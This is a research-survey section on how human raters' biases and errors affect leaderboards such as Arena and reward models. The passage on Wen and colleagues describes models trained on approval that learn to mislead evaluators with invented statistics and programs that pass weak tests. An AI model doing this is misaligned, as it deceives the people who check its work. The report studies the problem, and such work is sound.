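### Long answers and bold type

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured this in about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous models. They estimated how each feature changed an answer's odds of winning, controlling for which models wrote the two answers. The table converts those odds into the chance that an answer wins when it has one standard deviation more of the feature than an otherwise evenly matched rival.

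| Feature | Considered alone | Allowing for other formatting | Allowing for length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 56% | 54% | 53% |
| Headings | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Lists | 54% | 52% | 50% |
| Length | | | 52% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | 54% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold type, so the votes aren't enough to fully separate the effects of length and formatting. The remaining preference is slight and would rarely decide a vote between a good answer and a bad one. It could matter when two answers are close, and collecting more votes doesn't remove it.

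Such a preference isn't always a mistake, because a longer answer may cover something the shorter one left out, and headings can help a reader find it. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until answers began to repeat themselves, which is a sensible way to judge. But the site's developers write in *compar:IA* (2026) that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting, and a vote for the longer answer looks the same whether or not the voter read carefully.

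Bold type mattered less in conversations where the voter had asked more than one question. Perhaps engaging more with the answers makes people rely less on how the answers look. But voters decide whether to ask another question, so the difference may instead lie in the people or their questions.

A much smaller comparison, unrelated to the study by Rathi and colleagues, found no clear preference for formatting. In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of answers, one formatted and one in plain prose. They chose the formatted answer in 57 per cent of their 60 verdicts, which could easily be chance. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

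Checking the answers themselves gives better evidence of error. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a statistical method to pick out 100 of Anthropic's preference labels that seemed to reward length. New raters preferred the other answer in 47 of these cases, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random. In the suspect cases, the original rater had often chosen an answer with false information over a more accurate one. These were the worst labels the method could find, so the 47 per cent is weak evidence of how common the error is.

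Raters may prefer medical answers that are less safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared raters' preferences between AI answers to clinical cases with the answers' scores on a safety checklist. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was associated with lower scores on the items most critical to safety.

### After training on approval

A model trained on people's approval may learn to exploit errors like these. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

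The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the arguments, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the model had been through the training.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

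| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All verdicts wrong, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In the middle row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, if those who were unsure are counted as having rejected the answer.

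Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on arguments both times, and the students evaluating programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and supported by more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests. One program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set.

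The students' verdicts also show why agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. They correlated at 0.49 with the truth, as measured by the full set of tests. If two students' errors were unrelated, their verdicts would correlate with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, but the actual figure was 0.63. The students agreed with one another more than with the truth, probably because they took the same shortcut.

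The experiment used small models, and the reward for programs came from tests rather than people. When Wen and colleagues used a stricter reward based on correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

### Is this the mistake that Turing-test judges make?

Judges who picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over a real person seem to have made a similar mistake. They often judged who was human by who wrote casually, while Hosking and colleagues' raters seem to have judged whether statements were true partly by how confidently the model made them. Both signs are reasonable to use in everyday life, where people who know a subject often do speak with more confidence. But they fail when a model can write casually without being human or confidently without being right, and taking a majority vote doesn't help in those cases.

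Researchers wrote the Turing test persona on purpose, whereas Wen and colleagues didn't ask their models to mislead anyone. Their training on approval rewarded whatever evaluators would accept. The traits that win over judges are also almost opposite in the two cases. A witness who types five words without an apostrophe and claims to know little may pass as human, but would probably be rated poorly for advice about a rental deposit.

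A bigger difference is that the sign a rater relies on can itself make an answer better. Slang doesn't make a witness any more human, but a clear layout can make an answer more useful, and a kind reply helps a user who wants encouragement. Preferring such an answer is an error only if the rater was supposed to judge another quality, such as accuracy, or wrongly assumed that the answer had that quality. Raters can also check an answer's factual claims, while judges can't check a stranger's identity in the same way.

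### Time, tools and help

People can find errors if they have enough time. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the answer key came from three to five people working without a time limit. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read one, but the evaluators had three minutes. The researchers didn't vary the limit, so their results don't show how much extra time would have helped.

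Tools help only if raters use them well. Hosking and colleagues' raters could search the web, and Wen and colleagues' students could run the programs, yet both groups missed many errors. Asking raters about errors first may help a little. Raters who had checked an answer for specific faults gave overall scores that reflected those faults more closely than other raters' scores did, though they could still account only for the faults they had noticed.

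Raters looking for errors can also report ones that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that people had marked for problems such as factual errors or propaganda, and judged only 45.3 per cent of the marks correct. The crowdworkers had passed a qualifying task.

Warnings seem to have limited value. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

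AI assistance has worked well for finding factual errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined a collection of summaries that people had already checked against their source texts. A language model suggested further errors, favoring too many suggestions over too few, and human reviewers rejected the false alarms. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the first reviewers had judged consistent with the source, 128 contained errors. The reviewers couldn't settle every suggestion, and the count still omits any errors that both the people and the model missed.

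In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of these people saw labels suggested by an AI model. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they became more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Models graded against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people working alone. Raters can't check a suggested opinion against a source, as they could with a suspected factual error.

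## What do rating errors do to human-preference leaderboards?

Random errors by voters shrink the differences a leaderboard shows between AI models, but it still ranks the models correctly if it has enough votes. If voters share an error, a worse model can come first, and more votes only make its lead look more certain. Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, has published evidence of both problems. It now adjusts its scores for the length and formatting of answers, which moved many models up or down when Arena first tried it, but nobody has shown that the adjusted order is correct.

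### How votes become a ranking

Arena began at UC Berkeley as a PhD research project called Chatbot Arena, then became LMArena, and is now a company. In 2026 Arena reported over 10 million monthly users, more than 82 million votes and an annualised run rate of $100 million. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses battles in which visitors could vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

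To turn votes into scores, Arena uses a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single score, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every score would change nothing.

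| Lead in points | Share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 147 | 70% |
| 400 | 91% |

A computer searches for the scores that make all the recorded votes as likely as possible, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. The scores can also predict the result between two models that were never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 50 above C, A should beat C 70 per cent of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity, which isn't quite true of models that are good at different things.

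Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a public model before listing it, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Against evenly matched opponents, 1,000 votes leave a margin of error of about 22 rating points either way. Arena therefore shows each model's "rank spread", the range of ranks its margin of error allows.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes how the company cleans its votes. Arena limits how many votes on very common prompts can count, which removes about a tenth of all votes. It also discards conversations in which visitors tried to find out which model was answering and, since September 2025, votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. In the calculation, it gives extra weight to models that appear in few battles.

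### Two worked examples

Suppose that attentive voters prefer model A to model B 70 per cent of the time. That is a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.7 / 0.3) = 147 points. Now suppose that 30 per cent of votes come from people who click at random. A's share of the votes becomes:

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.64

The gap shrinks to 100 points. A is still ahead, but Arena would need about twice as many votes to be equally sure, because A's margin over an even split has fallen from 20 percentage points to 14. With this much random clicking, no model could win more than 85 per cent of its votes, so even a vastly better model would seem at most 301 points ahead of its opponent.

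In the other example, everybody reads carefully, but voters like long answers with plenty of headings. Model C is 50 points worse than model D in quality, so it should win 43 per cent of their battles. But C writes in the style voters like, which adds 80 points, so it leads D by 30 points and wins 54 per cent.

After 2,000 battles between the two models, the margin of error would be about 15 points, and the leaderboard would show a clear lead for the worse one. A million battles would shrink the margin of error but leave the same model ahead by the same amount.

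C may deserve some of the 80 points, since a clear layout can make an answer more useful. We can't tell how many from the votes alone, because they would look the same if C were simply 30 points better. To find out, somebody has to check the answers or measure the style.

### Voters and experts

Arena's 2024 paper, *Chatbot Arena*, includes a check of this kind. UC Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, re-judged 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. They didn't know which model had written which answer, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's share of wins and the lead each share implies.

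| Opponent | Voters | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% (254 points) | 89.4% (370) | 86.9% (329) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% (203 points) | 82.5% (269) | 89.4% (370) |

Voters ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, but with smaller gaps between them, which is the pattern random errors would produce. If the experts' average is right and all the voters' errors were random, about 18 to 27 per cent of the votes were coin flips. The paper attributes most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. The gaps would also have narrowed if voters shared a liking for something in the weaker models' answers.

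Voters agreed with individual experts on 73 to 83 per cent of battles, which the paper takes as support for the quality of the votes. But GPT-4 Turbo won so often that voters and experts would frequently have agreed by chance. Assuming no ties, voters and Expert 1 would have agreed by chance on about 75 per cent of the Llama battles, and they actually agreed on 72.8 per cent. In the other three voter-expert comparisons, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points above chance.

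The study is therefore stronger evidence for the ranking of models that are far apart than for individual votes. It doesn't show whether voters can correctly rank closely matched models.

Surge AI reports a much worse result, having disagreed with 52 per cent of the 500 Arena votes it examined. Surge AI sells human ratings, so it benefits if developers distrust votes from the public. Random votes would produce about as much disagreement. If that rate were typical, Arena votes would carry almost no information about quality as Surge AI judges it. That is hard to reconcile with voters' strong preference for GPT-4 Turbo over older models. The figure would be less surprising for battles between models of similar quality.

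### Taking style out of the score

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, tried to separate what models say from how they present it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's score in units of about 174 points. Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length, headings, bold type or lists. Each γ estimates how much voters favour that feature. β is then the model's estimated strength when both answers have the same style.

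LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length mattered most by far, with a γ of 0.249, while no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation was worth about 43 points, enough for the longer answer to win 56 per cent of otherwise even contests.

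These were some of the changes in rank, for all prompts and for a category of hard prompts. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

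The adjustment can take away credit that a model earned because, as LMSYS points out, explaining the reasoning behind an answer may make it both longer and better. It can also leave much of the bias in place, because it corrects only for features that someone has measured. For example, a model that states falsehoods confidently in short, plain paragraphs keeps all the votes that its confidence wins.

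In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emojis to the formula. Very cheerful answers had beaten neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, but once the formula accounted for the other factors, tone made only a small difference and emojis made practically none. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238. Cheerful answers may have won mostly because they were longer or came from better models.

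Arena's text ranking now adjusts for style by default, according to LLM Reference's page on *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's rival leaderboard uses a similar method that also adjusts for loading time, along with length and formatting, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Scale AI, too, sells human ratings and has an interest in presenting an alternative to Arena. The same adjustment doesn't suit every task. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in web searches, and it returned that ranking to the ordinary formula while it studied the difference.

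In 2026 Arena used the same technique on two other biases, adding a term for each to the formula. In March it began converting a tenth of ordinary chats with one model into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that gave the earlier answers. The preference for the left acts much like random error, as long as each model appears equally often on both sides. The developer's advantage doesn't cancel out, because it helps companies whose models visitors already use.

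### Many private versions, one public score

Developers can also benefit from errors in the votes, whether or not they mean to. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that a few companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

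When several versions of a model are rated, the highest score tends to be too high, even if the versions are identical, because it partly reflects luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena's *Our Response* objects that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher score and drop the lower one still gains from the noise.

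The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Using simulation, Singh and colleagues estimate about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena replies that they chose the simulated spread of scores arbitrarily, and that the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes on each, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 would be about 14 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would then correct this error.

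Developers' versions usually differ, however, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best one. But voters decide which is best, so the company may also be selecting for whatever voters wrongly reward. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, but the appeal of their styles varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner will be about 37 points above the average version. Fresh votes won't remove this lead, because the new voters like the same style.

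Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many versions as its system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy let developers test these models under anonymous labels (LMSYS, 2024). The software developer Simon Willison found Arena's first reply disappointing because it didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

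Arena still lets developers test several private versions of a model and withdraw any of them. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. This helps correct scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing the version whose style raters prefer.

The critics also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Once Arena stops showing a model, the model's score is still based on old prompts, so it may rank too low if users have since turned to tasks it does well. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

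Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Arena was defending its own product, and the critics' paper discloses that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of a model built to please voters came in April 2025, when Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick. The announcement, which Willison quotes, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Despite the label, many people assumed that it was the model they could download.

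LMArena then added the version Meta had released. It came 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with* (2025) reports. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta said it had tuned the model for conversation.

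The gap between second and 32nd place shows how much tuning can matter, but not how much of the gain came from voters' mistakes. Tuning for conversation may have made the model more pleasant to talk to, which is a reasonable thing to vote for. The experimental version fell when LMArena adjusted for style and tone, so presentation probably explains part of its success. Its much-discussed emojis may have contributed little, since emojis had only a small effect across all models.

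Arena has since tightened its rules for models scored before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model Arena tested, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs.

### When two votes decide first place

Even when raters don't share an error, first place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003 per cent of a set of Arena data, replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

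In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other wanted C++ project ideas for a student's CV. Upsets like these count heavily because the formula gives them a very low probability. For a model with about 5,000 votes, removing one loss in a battle it had a 90 per cent chance of winning would raise its score by roughly 0.16 points.

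The two versions must therefore have been a fraction of a point apart. The result shows that a model can rank first by accident, but not that two votes could lift a mediocre model to the top. The rank spread that Arena now publishes makes such near-ties easier to see.

Close scores also make manipulation more tempting, for instance to people who want a particular company to win. Arena's 2024 paper describes an early test for suspicious voters that compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 13 of 25 users who had typed meaningless or repetitive prompts and one of 25 normal users.

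A test of this kind can reduce random error, but it can't detect a mistake that most voters make.

### Harder prompts and checkable answers

A leaderboard might become more reliable if it counted only votes on difficult questions. In November 2025, Arena introduced rankings for eight occupational fields and an Expert ranking based on the 5.5 per cent of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. Arena doesn't require the people who vote on these prompts to be experts, though someone who writes a demanding question about contract law may well be a lawyer.

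Arena says that expert prompts separate models more sharply. Fewer careless votes could explain this, but so could larger real differences between models on hard questions. In the 2024 paper, which used an AI model as the judge for this comparison, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 97 per cent of sampled Python game-programming prompts but only 53 per cent of sampled prompts about films.

Style still affects rankings on hard prompts. In LMSYS's hard category, adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini down seven places and Claude 3 Opus up seven. Because the Expert category has only 5.5 per cent of the votes, its margins of error are about four times as wide as the full leaderboard's. Its ranking may therefore reduce one source of error but increase sampling error.

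It is also unclear how well Arena's ranking matches tests with checkable answers. No study from 2026 appears to have compared them systematically. Even a high correlation across all models would prove little, since almost any test scores the newest models above those of three years ago. A useful study would compare the rankings of models with similar scores.

The best evidence that the two can diverge comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, but with a different share from Arena for each copy. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, where an AI judge compared their answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with another model's, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

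| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard without improving its knowledge. ArenaHard results correlate closely with those of Arena's leaderboard, so the experiment is relevant to the leaderboard, although Arena argues that it isn't because ArenaHard uses no human votes. The experiment doesn't show how many points a model would gain with real voters. The improvement may also be real, because a model can learn to answer open questions better without learning new facts.

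Some newer leaderboards combine people's reactions with automatically recorded data. *DSArena* (2026) collects blind votes on data-science reports, voters' reasons, and measurements of how the analysis ran. Arena's own ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, scores agents on what happened during real tasks, such as whether users had to correct them and whether their commands failed, rather than on paired votes.

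These measures can be wrong too. Arena's original rules for spotting failed commands sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. The rules also scored agents on how quickly they recovered from errors, so an agent that made none earned no credit. Arena replaced the rules in October 2026, and many models' scores on that measure changed.

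## What do rating errors do to reward models?

Random errors in preference labels mostly make a reward model less certain, without changing which answers it scores higher. Errors that raters share do more harm, because the reward model learns to give high scores for the wrong thing, and the language model trained on those scores then does more of it. The best-documented improvement has come from people checking labels carefully, with search tools and written guidelines.

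### How a choice becomes a score

To train a reward model on preference labels, developers adjust it to lower a penalty called the loss, which depends on the scores, r, that it gives the chosen and rejected answers:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater would choose the first answer. This is the same Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses for its ranking, except that a reward model computes its scores from the text.

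If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training therefore changes the scores most where the model gives the rejected answer the higher score. Disagreement among raters limits how far the scores move apart. If 90 per cent of raters choose answer A over answer B, the average loss is lowest when A leads by ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 points.

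### Random flips

Suppose that raters record the wrong choice at random in a share e of cases. If a share p of correct labels would favour A, the share that actually favours A is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

The table uses e = 0.16, the lowest error rate that fits the 73 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's contractors.

| True share choosing A | Share in the labels | Gap without errors | Gap with errors |
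|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Rating errors shrink the gaps between responses, but the response that was ahead stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The main drawback is that developers need roughly twice as many labels to be equally sure of a close preference.

Experiments with deliberately damaged labels broadly support this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30 per cent of the labels in four public data sets and trained reward models of several sizes on them. The models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50 per cent, as the formula implies. Because guessing is right half of the time, keeping 79 per cent of its best accuracy can leave a model little better than chance. A model whose best accuracy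 was 70 per cent would fall to about 55 per cent.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which half of the labels were random, so about a quarter of all labels were reversed. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, fell from 84 to 76 per cent.

Much of the damage may not show up in a reward model's accuracy, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average score gap halved at 16 per cent of labels swapped in a small reward model and at 33 per cent in a larger one. By the formula, the gap should halve at 19 per cent if p is 0.9, and never later than 25 per cent, so the larger model held up better than predicted.

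Wu also found that reward models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, so the preference for long answers can't have come from them. It was probably a bias already in the underlying model that good labels would have corrected.

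The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps did much less harm. Real raters also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but a rater who can't tell which of two answers is better will still be right about half the time. Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, which is more like a misconception that all raters share about hard questions.

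### When training seeks out the mistake

Suppose an accurate answer deserves a score 0.5 points higher than a less accurate one, but the less accurate answer sounds more confident, and raters' preference for confidence adds 0.8 points to its score. A reward model trained on their ratings will score the less accurate answer 0.3 points higher. As with a leaderboard, collecting more labels from the same raters won't correct this.

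Training the language model then makes the problem worse, because the model generates many answers and training favours those with the highest scores. If confident answers score higher, the model will learn to sound confident in ways that no rater ever saw. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, became more persuasive without becoming much more accurate.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which a language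 model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula:

true reward = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model normally writes, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the curve bends downward. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to where it started at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly as the reward model picks from more answers, from about 2.4 with 1,000 answers to 3.2 with 60,000.

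The labels in this experiment contained no errors, since the large model always marked the answer it scored higher. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require mistakes by raters. A reward model that is too small, or was trained on too few examples, also has faults that optimisation can exploit. More labels reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance.

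Gao and colleagues also considered whether simple noise could explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 4 points above average will on average be 2 points better. Choosing answers with higher scores would then still improve quality, though by less than the increase in score. Because true quality actually fell, the reward models' errors can't all have been noise of this kind.

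The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference labels, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with them. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of labels, M. It grows roughly as

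√min(K, log M)

where K is d², the amount of optimisation. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's faults. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. By this formula, going from 10,000 labels to 20,000 raises the limit by less than 4 per cent.

The same curve still fitted well when 34 per cent of the labels were wrong. Like real raters' errors, these fell mostly on close pairs, but they were random. If random errors only reduce the number of useful labels, and doubling the number of labels brings so little, random errors should do fairly little harm. However, under the theory they can lower the gain at any given number of labels, and the experiments used no human raters.

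Wu's work shows that a reward model's own scores can mislead. For each of 200 prompts, reward models chose among up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, yet the scores of its choices rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so any mistakes in those labels counted as correct.

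### Two groups, one score

Labels can also distort a reward model even when every rater reports a real preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each one wins.

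In this invented example, half of the raters want a short answer and half want a long one. They would rate four possible answers out of 10 as follows:

| Answer | Raters who want it short | Raters who want it long | Average rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Long | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Rambling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The reward model ranks the medium answer first, though both groups think it is poor. It ranks first because everybody prefers it to the rambling one, and the comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. Without the rambling answer, the other three would tie.

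Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the harm is clearer. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. If 80 per cent of the users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, the reward model learns to score leaving it out ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher than mentioning it, however much the other 20 per cent need it.

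Collecting more labels from the same users won't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. But the ranking matches the average benefit when people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer, so pooling does less harm on some questions than on others.

One test of this problem used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. For each jailbreak prompt in the test, the reward model compared a safe answer with a harmful one.

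| Training labels and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the researchers' remedy, a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. If raters disagree about an answer, its range is wide. "Judged cautiously" means the researchers compared answers by a score near the bottom of the range, so an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other gets a low score. Without this caution, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1 per cent of the time. The method can reveal conflicts between raters but not a mistake they all make, because their labels would then agree.

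*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a newer model of this type and reports that it is 2.9 to 7.4 per cent more accurate than earlier reward models. Many of those were built on different language models, so the range of scores may not account for the whole gain.

### Checking and correcting labels

Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of reward models, provide the most detailed measurements of what better labels achieve. They found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data brought no improvement. In an early version of the project, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

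They also compared ways for people to check labels, using the average score on a set of reward-model tests.

| What the checkers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Written guidelines for each pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

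The checkers worked on a different set of pairs each time, and models trained on the unchecked sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 may therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 almost certainly isn't. Guidelines help raters apply the same standard, and search engines help them find false statements that a hurried reader would miss, so this procedure can reduce shared errors as well as random ones.

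Results on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can judge content separately from style, support this. On its hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the main 8-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 86.5 per cent of the time, and the earlier 70-billion-parameter model did so 54 per cent of the time. On the easiest pairs, they scored 97 and 92 per cent.

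Asking raters to justify their choices is a weaker check. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the rejected answer as the one they had picked. The raters missed the swap in 91 per cent of 200 such trials, and many defended an answer they had just turned down.

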